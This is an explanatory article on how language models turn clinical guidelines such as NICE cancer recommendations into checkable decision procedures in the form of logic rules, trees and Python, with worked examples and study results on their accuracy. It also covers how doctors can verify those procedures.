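# Diagnostic procedures that language models write from clinical guidelines, and how doctors can check them

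## What guidelines contain and what a doctor needs to check

In a clinical guideline, a professional or public body recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. Much of the advice is conditional, such as ordering a certain test if a patient is over a certain age and has certain symptoms. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write out this logic as a decision procedure, an explicit set of conditions and branches that leads from facts about a patient to a diagnosis or the next test. The procedure can be text, a tree or code, and the model or other software applies it to a patient's record. Doctors can follow the procedure by reading it, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside the model.

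### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

Diagnosis starts from findings, which are individual facts about the patient, such as a symptom, an age or a test result. The first few findings usually fit several conditions, so the doctor ranks those conditions in a list called a differential diagnosis and orders the tests most likely to change the ranking.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from the records of a Boston hospital. The patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the team's diagnostic software put the probability of cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, at 89%, even though the gallbladder had been removed. It put the probability of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at 5%. The probability of embolism rose to 45% after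 a CT scan of the abdomen and to 96% after a CT scan of the chest. Embolism was the correct diagnosis, and a doctor who had stopped at the first plausible explanation would have missed it.

For many diseases, specialists have agreed on written criteria for which findings are enough to make a diagnosis. The criteria for acute pancreatitis require at least two of three things: typical abdominal pain, a blood level of lipase or amylase (enzymes from the pancreas) at least three times the upper limit of normal, and characteristic changes on a scan. A patient with the pain and the raised enzymes therefore meets the criteria without a scan, and a patient with normal enzymes can still be diagnosed from the pain and a scan. If someone copied the rule with "and" between the three items, it would miss both patients.

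### What a guideline holds

Guidelines combine criteria of this kind with advice on whom to test and in what order. The pancreatic cancer guidance from NICE, the public body that issues guidelines for England and Wales, is a typical example. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses it as source material. One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people who are 60 or older, have lost weight and have at least one of constipation, diarrhoea, nausea, vomiting, abdominal pain, back pain or new-onset diabetes. This recommendation contains an age threshold that includes 60, a required condition (weight loss) and a list from which any one item is enough. Another recommendation applies to people whose imaging shows an abnormal pancreas, but excludes those with jaundice, a yellowing of the skin.

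All of this can be written as code with little room for dispute, but other passages need a doctor's judgment. Under the same recommendation, if the diagnosis is still unclear after the scan, the doctor should offer a further type of scan, an ultrasound examination with tissue sampling, or both. The recommendation gives no numerical threshold for an unclear diagnosis and leaves the choice of test to the doctor. NICE also uses "offer" for firm recommendations and "consider" for weaker ones, where a reasonable doctor might decide otherwise for a particular patient. For passages like these, whoever writes the procedure must either leave a question for the doctor to answer or make up a threshold that isn't in the guideline. An invented threshold is easy to overlook because it looks as exact as the real ones.

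### Why a model's own explanation is hard to check

A language model can explain a diagnosis without stating any procedure if a doctor asks it to. Suppose the model recommends an urgent CT scan for a 67-year-old patient, explaining that weight loss and back pain at this age raise concern about pancreatic cancer. Most doctors would accept this explanation, but it contains no definite rule that they could compare with the NICE guideline. The doctor cannot tell from it whether the model would have given a 58-year-old the same advice, whether back pain alone would have been enough, or whether the model used the guideline at all.

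More polished explanations would not solve this, since doctors already rate models' explanations very highly. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview model 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, and two physicians scored the write-ups on a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors in an American hospital. The scale measures how well a write-up presents reasoning, so a model could get a perfect score even if it reached its answers some other way.

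The worry that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer goes back at least to GPT-4. When prompted, GPT-4 could set out its answer as a differential diagnosis, a probability calculation or a step-by-step analysis, much as a doctor might. Its accuracy on free-response exam questions stayed between 72% and 78% across these styles. One explanation the researchers considered was that the model wrote the requested reasoning after the fact. The rationales still gave some indication of whether an answer was right. Two physicians reviewed 100 of them and found false statements or faulty logic in 65% of those behind wrong answers, compared with 18% of those behind right ones. They found no fault in the rationales for about a third of the wrong answers.

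Current systems still have this problem. Bao and colleagues point out that a transcript shows what an agent did, but the agent's explanation may leave out the findings that led to a particular decision. An explanation is faithful if the reasoning it gives is the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing a finding and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Three separate checks

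Because the procedure is written down, a doctor can examine it directly. The examination has three parts, illustrated here with the 67-year-old and the NICE recommendation on CT scans.

Checking the procedure against the guideline means reading the two side by side. The model may have written "over 60" where the guideline has "60 and over", dropped the word "urgent", or left out one of the seven symptoms. This check measures fidelity, which is how exactly the procedure reproduces the content of the guideline. Because it doesn't involve a patient, a specialist can do it once, without hurry, for everyone the procedure will apply to, and needs to repeat it only when the guideline changes. Source links, which connect each step to the guideline sentence it is based on, make the check much faster.

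The findings have to be checked against the record for every new patient, because even a correct procedure can give the wrong answer if a finding is wrong. For example, if a step depends on whether the patient has lost weight, a person or a program has to read the notes and answer yes or no. The notes may describe weight loss that was intentional, or mention diabetes that the patient's mother had. They may also not mention weight at all, which doesn't mean it was normal.

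To check the conclusion against both, the doctor goes through the conditions with the patient's findings and sees whether the result follows. For a 67-year-old with weight loss and back pain, it does. When a rule engine has applied the procedure, this check is close to a formality, because a rule engine is ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same findings. When a language model has applied it, the doctor has more to check, since the model may skip a condition or reach its answer without using the procedure. In either case, the doctor still has to judge whether the rule suits this patient, because no software makes that judgement for them. For example, a patient who had a clear CT scan last week still meets every condition in the recommendation.

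Even when a procedure and a conclusion pass all three checks, the patient can still be harmed if the guideline is wrong or was written without such patients in mind. The scheme also depends on busy doctors doing the checks well, and only trials with doctors can show whether they will.

### Computable guidelines before language models

For decades, people have wanted guidelines in a form that a computer can run. Arden Syntax, one of the older formats, stores medical logic as self-contained modules, each covering a single decision, such as whether to send the doctor an alert. GLIF, the Guideline Interchange Format, represents a guideline as a flowchart. PROforma breaks a guideline into tasks, including decisions, enquiries and plans. For all three formats, a person who understood both the medicine and the formal language had to read the guideline, settle its ambiguities, enter the logic, and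 repeat the work for each new edition.

Gupta and colleagues write that all three formats share the burden of this manual labour, and that existing approaches have typically dealt with one disease at a time and do not scale. Citing an earlier review, they say that a computable guideline should be faithful to its source, that each piece of its logic should be traceable to the text, and that the method should work across many guidelines. Careful experts can provide fidelity and traceability by hand. A language model might remove the labour of doing this for hundreds of guidelines and keeping up with revisions.

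### How well models diagnose on their own

In 2024, models did not reliably follow guidelines without written procedures, which strengthens the case for using them. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients had appendicitis (957), cholecystitis (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall (257). In one version of the test, the model received all the relevant information at once. In the other, it received only the history of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis.

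When given all the information on a subset of 80 patients, the models trailed four hospital doctors by 16 to 25 percentage points. The three models that could also gather information themselves did worse when they had to, averaging 45.5% to 54.9% accuracy over the full set. They skipped steps that the guidelines require. WizardLM asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases, and OASST requested pancreatic enzymes in 56.5% of pancreatitis cases, although those enzymes are one of the three criteria for the disease. Hager and colleagues also showed the models single laboratory values next to their normal ranges and asked whether each was low, normal or high, which takes only basic numeracy. OASST recognised 77% of the high values and Llama 2 Chat recognised half. Changing the order of the same information moved accuracy by as much as 18 points for one disease.

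Those models were Meta's Llama 2 and its derivatives, because the terms of use prohibited sending the records to OpenAI or Google. The results are now out of date as a measure of what models can do. *MedGuideX* (2026), which trains models on the decision logic of guidelines, still uses 1,000 of the cases as a test.

A current model does far better on admissions from the same hospital database, though the set of cases is not identical. Bao and colleagues ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases, and it had to request its own tests. It was right in 91.7% of cases on average, with 99.2% for appendicitis, 98.1% for pancreatitis, 95.6% for diverticulitis and 91.0% for cholecystitis. Four board-certified physicians had earlier correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions sampled from the benchmark that supplied most of these cases. The agent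 did much worse on some diseases, identifying 53% of the pneumonias and 40% of the bleeds around the brain, though only seven patients had such a bleed.

Real emergency cases with much less information support the same conclusion. Brodeur and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians for differential diagnoses on 79 patients at three moments in their care. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases and the physicians in 54.4% and 48.1%. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 has 76 patients and reports 67.1% for o1 and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language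 model* that the model gave second opinions on paper and made no decisions about patients in real time. His objection fairly limits what the study shows, but the comparison of diagnoses is still valid.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Network Open*) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 vignettes (short written patient cases made for testing), from the differential diagnosis to the management plan. The models did best on the final diagnosis, but their failure rates on the differential frequently exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, when a doctor would keep several possibilities open.

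The 80% figure reflects strict scoring. A model failed a question unless it listed every correct option and no incorrect one, so a single omission from a long list counted as much as a wholly wrong answer. Overall accuracy on the same vignettes was between 81% and 90%. The team also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, gave them no access to guidelines and did not compare them with doctors. Brodeur and colleagues used an easier test, whether the true diagnosis was anywhere on the list, and o1-preview passed it in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. The two results are compatible, because a model may usually include the right disease and still draw up a poor list of the alternatives that a doctor ought to rule out.

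The clearest evidence that a model can reach the right diagnosis without a proper work-up comes from *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote its 333 cases, each with a simulated patient, a set of tests to order and a hidden list of the questions and actions that a proper assessment requires. Claude Opus 5 recorded the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases. It took all the required actions in 44.1%, and met every requirement at once in 29.4%, the best result of the 31 models. GPT-5.3-codex was right in 84.4% of cases but took all the required actions in only 8.7%. The marking is strict, because one omission fails a case and the median case requires five actions and four questions. The standard is also the case author's own list, which may not match a published guideline. Even so, the diagnostic score alone would not show a doctor how often the model skipped a required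 action.

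## How a language model turns a guideline into a decision procedure

Distilling a guideline means having a language model extract its decision logic and write it out as a procedure. (In machine learning, the word also has an unrelated meaning, which is training a small model on the output of a large one.) In the method that worked for Gupta and colleagues, the model lists the medical terms in the guideline, then the relations between them, and only then writes the rules. When they instead gave Claude Opus 4.5 the guideline and asked for rules directly, with no examples, the programs it wrote contained syntax errors and could not run.

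Other teams divide the work differently, but they all have to choose the guideline text at the start, then join the separate rules and check them at the end. Meaning can be lost at any of these steps, and losses at the start are the hardest to notice because the missing text never reaches the later steps.

### Choosing and cutting the text

The recommendation on urgent CT scans comes from NICE's guideline on suspected cancer. Gupta and colleagues used this guideline together with NICE's guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer, and kept only the sections on diagnosis and staging. The recommendation they print as the original is shorter than NICE's. A guide for GPs by the charity Pancreatic Cancer Action (2025) has the fuller wording, in which a "direct access" CT scan should happen within two weeks, or an urgent ultrasound if CT is not available. "Direct access" means that the GP remains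 responsible for the patient and acts on the result.

None of this is in the shortened text. A GP whose patient can't get a CT scan would find no alternative in the resulting rule, and a reviewer who compared the rule with the shortened text wouldn't notice the omission. A reviewer checking the rule's fidelity needs the published guideline, because the text given to the model may already be incomplete.

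Selecting passages by hand works for a few guidelines, but thousands need automatic filters. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected passages by hand for headache and prostate cancer, and for low back pain they gave the model a picture of the official flowchart. In *GuideSkill*, Cao, Shen and colleagues (2026) began with a public collection of 37,970 documents and discarded 33,058 because they came from a crowd-sourced site of uneven quality. They then removed very short documents, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge from the opening of each remaining one whether it contained usable clinical advice, and cut the longest 5%. That left 3,938 guidelines, 1,585 of them from NICE. The last cut may have removed some of the broadest guidelines, since a document that covers dozens of cancers is bound to be long.

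For GuideSkill, Claude Opus 4.8 then extracted only the recommendations that end in confirming or ruling out a disease. The team excluded advice on whether to order a scan, so the NICE recommendation on CT would not have qualified. This restriction suits GuideSkill, which is meant to score candidate diagnoses, but many guidelines are largely about whom to test. The 3,938 guidelines yielded 1,200 recommendations, about three for every ten documents.

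Long guidelines also need to be split up. Deng and colleagues divided theirs into coherent segments and had the model build a small tree from each. Splitting can lose a condition that a guideline states only once for a whole chapter. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2026), a draft update that went out for consultation in January, contains an example. Its first recommendation on ovarian cancer is to refer patients to a gynaecological cancer service if an examination finds fluid in the abdomen, or a mass in the abdomen or pelvis. A paragraph above it restricts the recommendation to adults with female reproductive organs. A model that received only the recommendation could write a rule that refers men with fluid in the abdomen to that service.

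### Terms, relations and rules

The rules in Gupta and colleagues' method are written in answer set programming, a language for stating logical conditions. A program called a solver then applies the rules. Each of the three steps has its own prompt, and all three prompts contain the same six worked examples. The examples come from the pancreatic guidance, so the prompts for converting that guidance already contained finished versions of some of the rules. Lung cancer is the fairer test of the method because the team used the same pancreatic examples there.

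The model first lists the constants, the medical terms that the rules will mention. It sorts them into categories such as symptoms, imaging and procedures, which are loosely based on the standard clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT. For the CT recommendation, the list would include the scan, weight loss and the seven features.

Even a list like this requires choices about how to group its items. The reference service BMJ Best Practice, in its *NICE summary*, prints the same seven features as five bullet points, with diarrhoea or constipation as one item and nausea or vomiting as another. The grouping makes no difference here because any one feature is enough. If the guideline required two, a patient with only nausea and vomiting would qualify under the list of seven but not the list of five.

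The second step defines predicates, which are statements with blanks for the constants. For example, the predicate "have" takes a symptom, and "offer" takes a scan or a procedure. A predicate with two blanks can hold both an action and its urgency. Gupta and colleagues found that the model rarely created predicates with more than one blank and tended to leave out details that had no blank to go into. In one rule it wrote that the patient needs surveillance but not that the surveillance was for pancreatic cancer, and in others it dropped qualifiers such as "urgent". It also kept some long phrases whole, such as "enhancing solid component in the cyst". This preserves the wording, but the solver cannot connect the phrase with other rules about cysts.

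In the third step, the model combines constants and predicates into rules. This is the CT rule from Gupta and colleagues, with the features in alphabetical order:

```
consider("CT", "urgent") :-
    age(X), X >= 60,
    have("weight_loss"),
    1 { have("abdominal_pain"); have("back_pain");
        have("constipation"); have("diarrhoea");
        have("nausea"); have("new_onset_diabetes");
        have("vomiting") } 7.
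```

The conclusion is to the left of the ":-" sign and the conditions are to the right. A comma between conditions means "and". The numbers around the curly brackets are the minimum and maximum number of items that can hold. The maximum of seven has no effect, because the list has only seven items.

One of the six worked examples, NICE's advice on a diagnosis that is still unclear after a CT scan, shows how the notation represents a doctor's freedom to choose. The rule puts the two follow-up tests in brackets with a minimum of one and a maximum of two, so the doctor can choose either or both. It treats the unclear diagnosis as a finding that someone has to supply.

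The same example also names one predicate inconsistently, as "findings_from_imaging" in its list of predicates and "findings_from_procedure" in the rule. A solver treats these as unrelated names, so if the patient's data arrived under the first, the rule would never apply, even though it is valid. The inconsistency probably does no harm in this system, because the model that reads the patient's record takes its predicate names from the finished rules. In a hospital that feeds in data from its own database, such a mismatch could suppress a recommendation without warning.

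Settling the lists of constants and predicates before the model writes any rules seems to limit made-up content. Reviewers found only one case in the pancreatic rules, where the model wrote "pancreatic protocol CT", a term that appears often in the nearby text, although the guideline has an ordinary CT. A doctor can also correct the lists before the model writes rules from them.

It is less clear that the three steps produce better rules. Gupta and colleagues compared them with a single prompt that contained the same examples and asked for the rules directly. Clinicians rated the three-step rules higher for pancreatic cancer but slightly lower for lung cancer, where the difference could easily be due to chance. The three-step method left fewer recommendations without a rule, which is useful because a reviewer can correct a flawed rule more easily than notice a missing one.

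### The same recommendation as text, tree and code

The CT rule can also be written as a plain sentence: if the patient is at least 60, has lost weight and has one or more of the seven features, consider an urgent CT scan. Any doctor can read this, and it keeps NICE's "consider". But plain English can leave it unclear which conditions belong together. In "weight loss and back pain or nausea", for example, nausea alone may or may not be enough, and whoever applies the rule has to decide. Gupta and colleagues gave their reviewers a stiffly worded English version alongside each logic rule, with every "and" and "at least" spelled out, so that the reviewers would not depend on the programming notation.

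As a tree, the recommendation becomes a series of questions:

```
Aged 60 or over?
  no  -> go to the next recommendation
  yes -> Weight loss?
           no  -> go to the next recommendation
           yes -> At least one of the seven features?
                    no  -> go to the next recommendation
                    yes -> consider an urgent CT scan
```

A doctor can follow this tree and see at once which question comes next. But NICE lists the conditions without ranking them, so the tree's writer chose the order of the questions. The writer must also decide where each "no" leads, and so how the recommendations follow one another, which the guideline may not specify.

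Rules that count criteria, such as "at least two of three", can be awkward to write as a tree. CPGPrompt's data format handles them well, with one type of node for a single yes-or-no feature and another for counting rules. In *Text2MDT* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project on Chinese guidelines and textbooks, a node could join its conditions only with "and" or only with "or". The CT recommendation still fits, with age and weight loss in one node and the seven features in the next. The two-of-three criteria for acute pancreatitis fit only in a roundabout way. The first node has to check for the pain, and later nodes check whether patients who have it meet either of the other two criteria, and whether everyone else meets both. This gives the correct result, but few doctors would recognise their criteria in it.

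In Python, a common programming language, the recommendation could look like this:

```
def consider_urgent_ct(patient):
    features = ["abdominal_pain", "back_pain", "constipation",
                "diarrhoea", "nausea", "new_onset_diabetes",
                "vomiting"]
    return (patient["age"] >= 60
            and patient["weight_loss"]
            and any(patient[f] for f in features))
```

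Code handles arithmetic, dates and scores easily, and programmers can test it with standard tools. For most doctors it is the hardest of the four forms to check, partly because there are many correct ways to write the same rule.

The forms also differ in how they handle a missing finding. The Python function stops with an error if it needs the patient's weight history and finds no entry, although a programmer could easily make it treat the gap as a "no". In answer set programming, the solver treats anything missing from the data as false, so the condition "not jaundice" holds both for a patient whom a doctor has examined and found not to be jaundiced and for one whose notes do not mention jaundice. Gupta and colleagues name this as a limitation and write that doctors would have to make sure the data distinguish absent findings from unknown ones.

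The logic form is easier to maintain than a tree because each rule is separate. When NICE changes one recommendation, an editor can replace one rule without changing the others. In a tree, changing one step may affect every branch below it.

Code can look more exact than it is. GuideSkill has one Python function for each disease, which places the patient on a four-step scale: not supported, compatible, strongly suggestive or confirmed. The team devised this scale itself, so the model has to decide which step to assign to each criterion in the guideline. The function for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that produces small clumps of cells called granulomas, returns "confirmed" if a biopsy shows granulomas of the right type and a variable named "mimics_excluded" is true. Someone else has to supply the value of that variable, which means doing the difficult part of the diagnosis: ruling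 out tuberculosis, fungal infection, cancer and other conditions that look similar.

### Joining the pieces

A guideline yields dozens of separate rules, and several guidelines may cover the same disease. Cao and colleagues group their 1,200 recommendations by disease, using the three-character codes of the International Classification of Diseases, and have the model merge each group into a single statement. They instruct the model to keep every distinct criterion and threshold and to add nothing. The model then turns the merged statements into 349 Python functions, one for each disease code.

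A second stage revises these functions using 13,052 patient cases with known diagnoses. The model explains why the findings in each case support the diagnosis, looks for criteria that recur across cases, and turns them into rules. The team added functions this way for 267 disease codes that the guidelines had not covered. A doctor reviewing one of these added functions has no guideline passage to compare it with, and so has to judge whether its rules are medically sound.

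Merging gets harder when recommendations overlap. A new recommendation in NICE's draft is to "offer" urgent investigation or a referral for suspected cancer to people aged 60 and over with unexplained weight loss of more than 5% within six months. The 67-year-old with weight loss and back pain could fall under both this recommendation and the weaker one to "consider" a CT scan. A set of independent logic rules would return both, and the doctor would see that one is firmer than the other. A tree that stops at the first action it reaches, as in CPGPrompt, would return only the one that comes first.

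The overlap could also cause errors in the rules themselves. The new rule has a 5% threshold for weight loss, but the CT recommendation gives no percentage. If the model uses one constant called "weight loss" for both, it may wrongly apply the threshold to the CT rule or drop it from the new one.

An older approach avoids much of this by starting from flowcharts drawn by medical authors. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MedDM*, extracted about 100,000 images from some 5,000 textbooks, guidelines and consensus documents, and selected 1,202 flowcharts. Image recognition software identified the boxes, arrows and text, and graduate students checked the results in two rounds, so no language model had to interpret prose. But only 443 of the flowcharts were for diagnosis, while the rest were for treatment, and the method doesn't work for guidelines without a flowchart.

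Flowcharts also change when they become trees. In a flowchart, a path can return to an earlier step, for example to repeat a test, and several paths can meet at the same box, but a tree allows neither. Li and colleagues cut each loop and put a copy of the earlier step at the end of the path, which loses the instruction to repeat the loop. Where paths met, they copied the shared step onto each branch, so an editor who later changes one copy has to remember to change the others.

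### Checking the form and keeping the source

Software can check whether a procedure is well formed, and a model can usually repair the errors the software finds. *Agentic Generation of Structured Clinical Specifications for Digital Healthcare Services* (Guindani, Camilli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MARACTUS that works this way. A model writes a tree, and a syntax checker compares it with a fixed grammar. If there are errors, the model gets the tree back with a list of them, for up to three attempts in total. The trees are for adjusting ventilators and anaesthetic infusions, not for diagnosis, but the technique would work for both.

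Of 80 trees, 62 were well formed at the first attempt and 78 by the third. All 40 from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini were well formed at the first attempt, while 18 of the 40 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had errors. Including two worked examples in the prompt reduced the number of trees with errors at the first attempt from 16 of 40 to 2 of 40. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that their model could not write a valid program without examples but made no syntax errors with them.

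A syntax checker cannot detect medical errors in a well-formed tree. When Deng and colleagues compared their generated trees with the guidelines by hand, they found that the model had sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient must meet. A node that requires all three features where the guideline requires only two of them would still pass the syntax check. The model also sometimes failed to treat time limits, such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks, as separate conditions. The team corrected such errors by rewording the prompt and generating the tree again, so CPGPrompt's trees depend on human review as well as the model.

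Small errors in early steps can make the final decision tree wrong, as *Text2MDT* shows. In its three-stage method, the model extracts simple statements, such as that a patient's treatment is a certain drug, groups them into nodes, and connects the nodes into a tree. When Zhu and colleagues gave a small open model the correct nodes, it assembled exactly the right tree in about 75% of cases. When it had to work from its own output in the first two stages, the figure fell to 47%. Today's models are much stronger, and requiring an exact match is a strict test, but errors will still accumulate unless someone corrects them between steps.

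A doctor needs source links to make those corrections, and they are easiest to attach while the model is writing. Gupta and colleagues number their rules in NICE's format, such as 1.1.4, so a doctor can go from a rule to the recommendation behind it. With a link to the published CT recommendation, a doctor would have seen within seconds that the ultrasound was missing.

Merging sources makes it harder to link each step to the passage it came from. GuideSkill's prompt for extracting recommendations has fields for the disease, its code and the recommendation, but not for the source passage. When the team later asked a clinician to review some of the functions, they prepared tables that linked each rule to a numbered passage. MARACTUS gives the model five or ten documents at once, including guidelines, research articles and textbooks, so a single step may draw on several documents and have no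 single source sentence.

### Wording that has no exact translation

Some passages lose meaning when they are turned into a procedure, however carefully the model works. NICE's draft defines "persistent" symptoms as those that last longer than self-limiting problems normally would, and leaves the exact period to the health professional. A faithful procedure therefore has to let the doctor judge whether a symptom is persistent instead of setting a number of weeks.

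Emphasis is also hard to translate into a procedure. The draft recommends tests for ovarian cancer in women who report bloating or certain other symptoms persistently or frequently, "particularly more than 12 times per month" and "especially" if they are 50 or over. Neither number is a requirement, so a model that treats them as requirements would wrongly exclude a 45-year-old woman who feels bloated ten times a month. If the model leaves the numbers out, the procedure no longer reflects that some patients are at higher risk. Most of the notations have no natural way to express a condition that adds weight without being necessary.

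Cross-references cause a more mechanical problem. Several recommendations in the draft apply to people with "symptoms that suggest ovarian cancer" and refer the reader to recommendations 1.5.1 to 1.5.5 for those symptoms. One of the five lists no symptoms and only advises patients to return to their GP if things get worse. To write the rule, the model needs all five recommendations and has to identify the relevant parts. If it is given only one segment, it may store the whole phrase as a constant, and somebody will then have to decide whether the patient has such symptoms without the list.

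The order of steps is also hard to capture. NICE recommends offering a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct. Claude Opus 4.5 consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure, so the rule included the right scan but not the timing, which is the point of the recommendation. Other sentences in a guideline should not become rules at all. For example, NICE wants every cancer alliance, a regional grouping of health services, to have rapid access to a certain type of scan, but this does not affect what to do for a particular patient.

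People also disagree about how to translate guidelines. For *Text2MDT*, two trained annotators independently turned the same passages into trees. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.83 on the individual statements in a passage but only 0.37 on the trees, which show how those statements fit together. Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could run automatic conversion while it is still drafting a guideline, and treat a recommendation that converts badly as a sign that its wording is vague or inconsistent. The committee could then clarify what it meant before the guideline is published.

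## How accurate the procedures are when no expert helps write them

Researchers often call a method automatic even though people corrected the procedures before testing them. An expert can write a procedure, correct a model's draft, or grade the finished procedure without changing it. Test scores show how well the model works alone only if the expert just grades, because part of a corrected draft's score comes from the expert's changes.

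CPGPrompt's results, for example, describe trees that Deng and colleagues had already corrected. *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (Kim and Wang, 2025) tested programs for diagnosing mood disorders before and after correction. Gupta and colleagues asked clinicians to grade the rules as the models wrote them, and so did Cao and colleagues. *Generation of guideline-based clinical decision trees in oncology using large language models* (Miao, Rodriguez Almaraz and colleagues, 2024) did the same with decision trees for cancer subtypes. *Towards Explainable Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had a model collect diagnostic knowledge from patient records and medical literature, and compared it with knowledge that experts had written.

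| Work | What the model wrote | What people did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Trees for five cancers | Clinicians graded them against their own trees |
| Kim and Wang, first versions | Programs for four mood disorders | Fixed only syntax, in two of three programs |
| Kim and Wang, final version | The best of those programs | Corrected its logic before the test |
| CPGPrompt | Trees for three conditions | Corrected them through the prompt before the test |
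| Gupta and colleagues | 96 rules for two cancers | Three clinicians graded all of them |
| Cao and colleagues | Hundreds of functions | One clinician graded ten |
| Huang and colleagues | Facts linking findings to diagnoses | Raters graded a sample of 100 |

Even when experts only graded the results, people had shaped those results beforehand. Gupta's team chose the guideline sections and put six finished examples in the prompt, and Cao's team designed the scale its functions use to score a patient.

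### Rules for pancreatic and lung cancer

The most thorough grading is that of Gupta and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 40 rules from the pancreatic cancer guidance and 56 from the lung cancer guidance, and three clinicians judged them independently. For each recommendation they chose one of five ratings:

- no translation, if the recommendation had not led to a rule
- correct translation
- incorrect translation, if the rule was medically or logically wrong
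- missing key information, if the rule was incomplete "but still clinically effective"
- hallucinated content, if the rule mentioned something that was not in the guideline

Accuracy averaged 54.8% on lung cancer, the fairer test of the method, and was higher on pancreatic cancer. The rules' most common fault was leaving something out, such as the word "urgent". Wrong logic and made-up content were rare.

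The clinicians mostly agreed with each other, but they disagreed about whether to accept some of the rules. Their agreement score was 0.72 for both cancers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The team's single prompt scored slightly higher on lung cancer, at 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.25). The test used only three scores for each method, one from each clinician, so it reflects how much the clinicians differed but not how the scores might change with other recommendations or if the model wrote the rules again.

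The prompt's finished example for the CT recommendation wrongly turns "aged 60 and over" into "X > 60", which excludes patients who are exactly 60. Claude's rule has the right threshold. People who write logic by hand also make mistakes, so an expert's version is not a perfect standard.

### The same rules on 20 patients

Oncologists then wrote 20 vignettes of people with pancreatic disease. Claude turned each vignette into findings, and a solver applied the rules. Gupta and colleagues compared the resulting recommendations with a reference that clinicians had validated.

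The reference contained 77 recommendations across the 20 patients. The model's rules produced 59 of them, so recall, the share of the right recommendations that were produced, was 76.6%. The rules also produced seven incorrect recommendations, so precision, the share of produced recommendations that were right, was 89.4%. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 82.5%. Six of the 20 patients got exactly the right set of recommendations, and 12 were missing at least one.

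The rules always found the one easy recommendation, which applied to all 20 patients. They found 39 of the other 57 recommendations, or 68%.

Seven of the 18 misses concerned recommendation 1.1.5, which covers further tests if the diagnosis is still unclear after a CT scan. The system missed it for all seven patients it should have applied to, although the prompt contained a finished rule for it. The team attributes most errors on the vignettes to the findings that Claude extracted, not to the rules. Whether the fault here was in the findings or the rule, missing the recommendation every time suggests a single cause that a reviewer could find and fix. Fixing it would raise recall from 77% to 86%.

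The reference is also questionable, because it does not apply recommendation 1.1.5 to the patient in the first vignette, whose diagnosis is also unclear after a CT scan. The 20 vignettes together triggered only about 64% of the rules. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to expect a completely correct model of a guideline without human oversight, and that their system is not ready for clinical use.

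### How a high score can hide a dangerous omission

GuideSkill's functions were rated much higher. One clinician reviewed ten of them, five written from guidelines and five from patient cases. The five from guidelines contained 42 rules, and the clinician found 40 of them (95.2%) consistent with the guideline passages behind them. None of the five had a major clinical error. After Cao and colleagues revised the guideline functions using patient cases, the clinician would have accepted nine of the ten functions unchanged or with minor edits.

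With only 42 rules, the true share could plausibly lie between about 84% and 99%, and nobody knows whether a second clinician would have given the same ratings. The questionnaire also had a rating for rules that the guideline only partially supports, and it is unclear from the published results whether the 95.2% includes them.

The two studies measured accuracy differently, so their scores don't show that GuideSkill translates guidelines almost twice as well as the method of Gupta and colleagues. Cao's clinician judged whether the guideline supported the rules the model had written. Gupta's clinicians started from the guideline's recommendations, so a recommendation without a rule counted against the model. If a guideline has ten recommendations and a model writes perfect rules for five of them, it scores 100% by Cao's measure and 50% by Gupta's.

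Cao's clinician was also asked to judge omissions, but only against the passages provided, so this check would not have revealed a criterion the model had overlooked elsewhere in the guideline.

A condition missing from a rule can be just as hard to see in an average. For the CT recommendation, combining three ages (59, 60 and 61), the presence or absence of weight loss, and every combination of the seven features gives 768 hypothetical patients, of whom 254 qualify for a scan. A rule that left out vomiting would still give the right answer for 766 of them, or 99.7%. It would be wrong only for the two patients, aged 60 and 61, who have lost weight and have vomiting as their only other feature. In a clinic, the rule would miss every patient like them, and the software would not warn anyone, because a missing condition does not produce an error message.

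Small error rates also add up across rules. If each rule has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a function has no errors is about 66% with eight rules and 13% with 40. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster, but they show why a specialist has to read the whole procedure instead of relying on high average accuracy.

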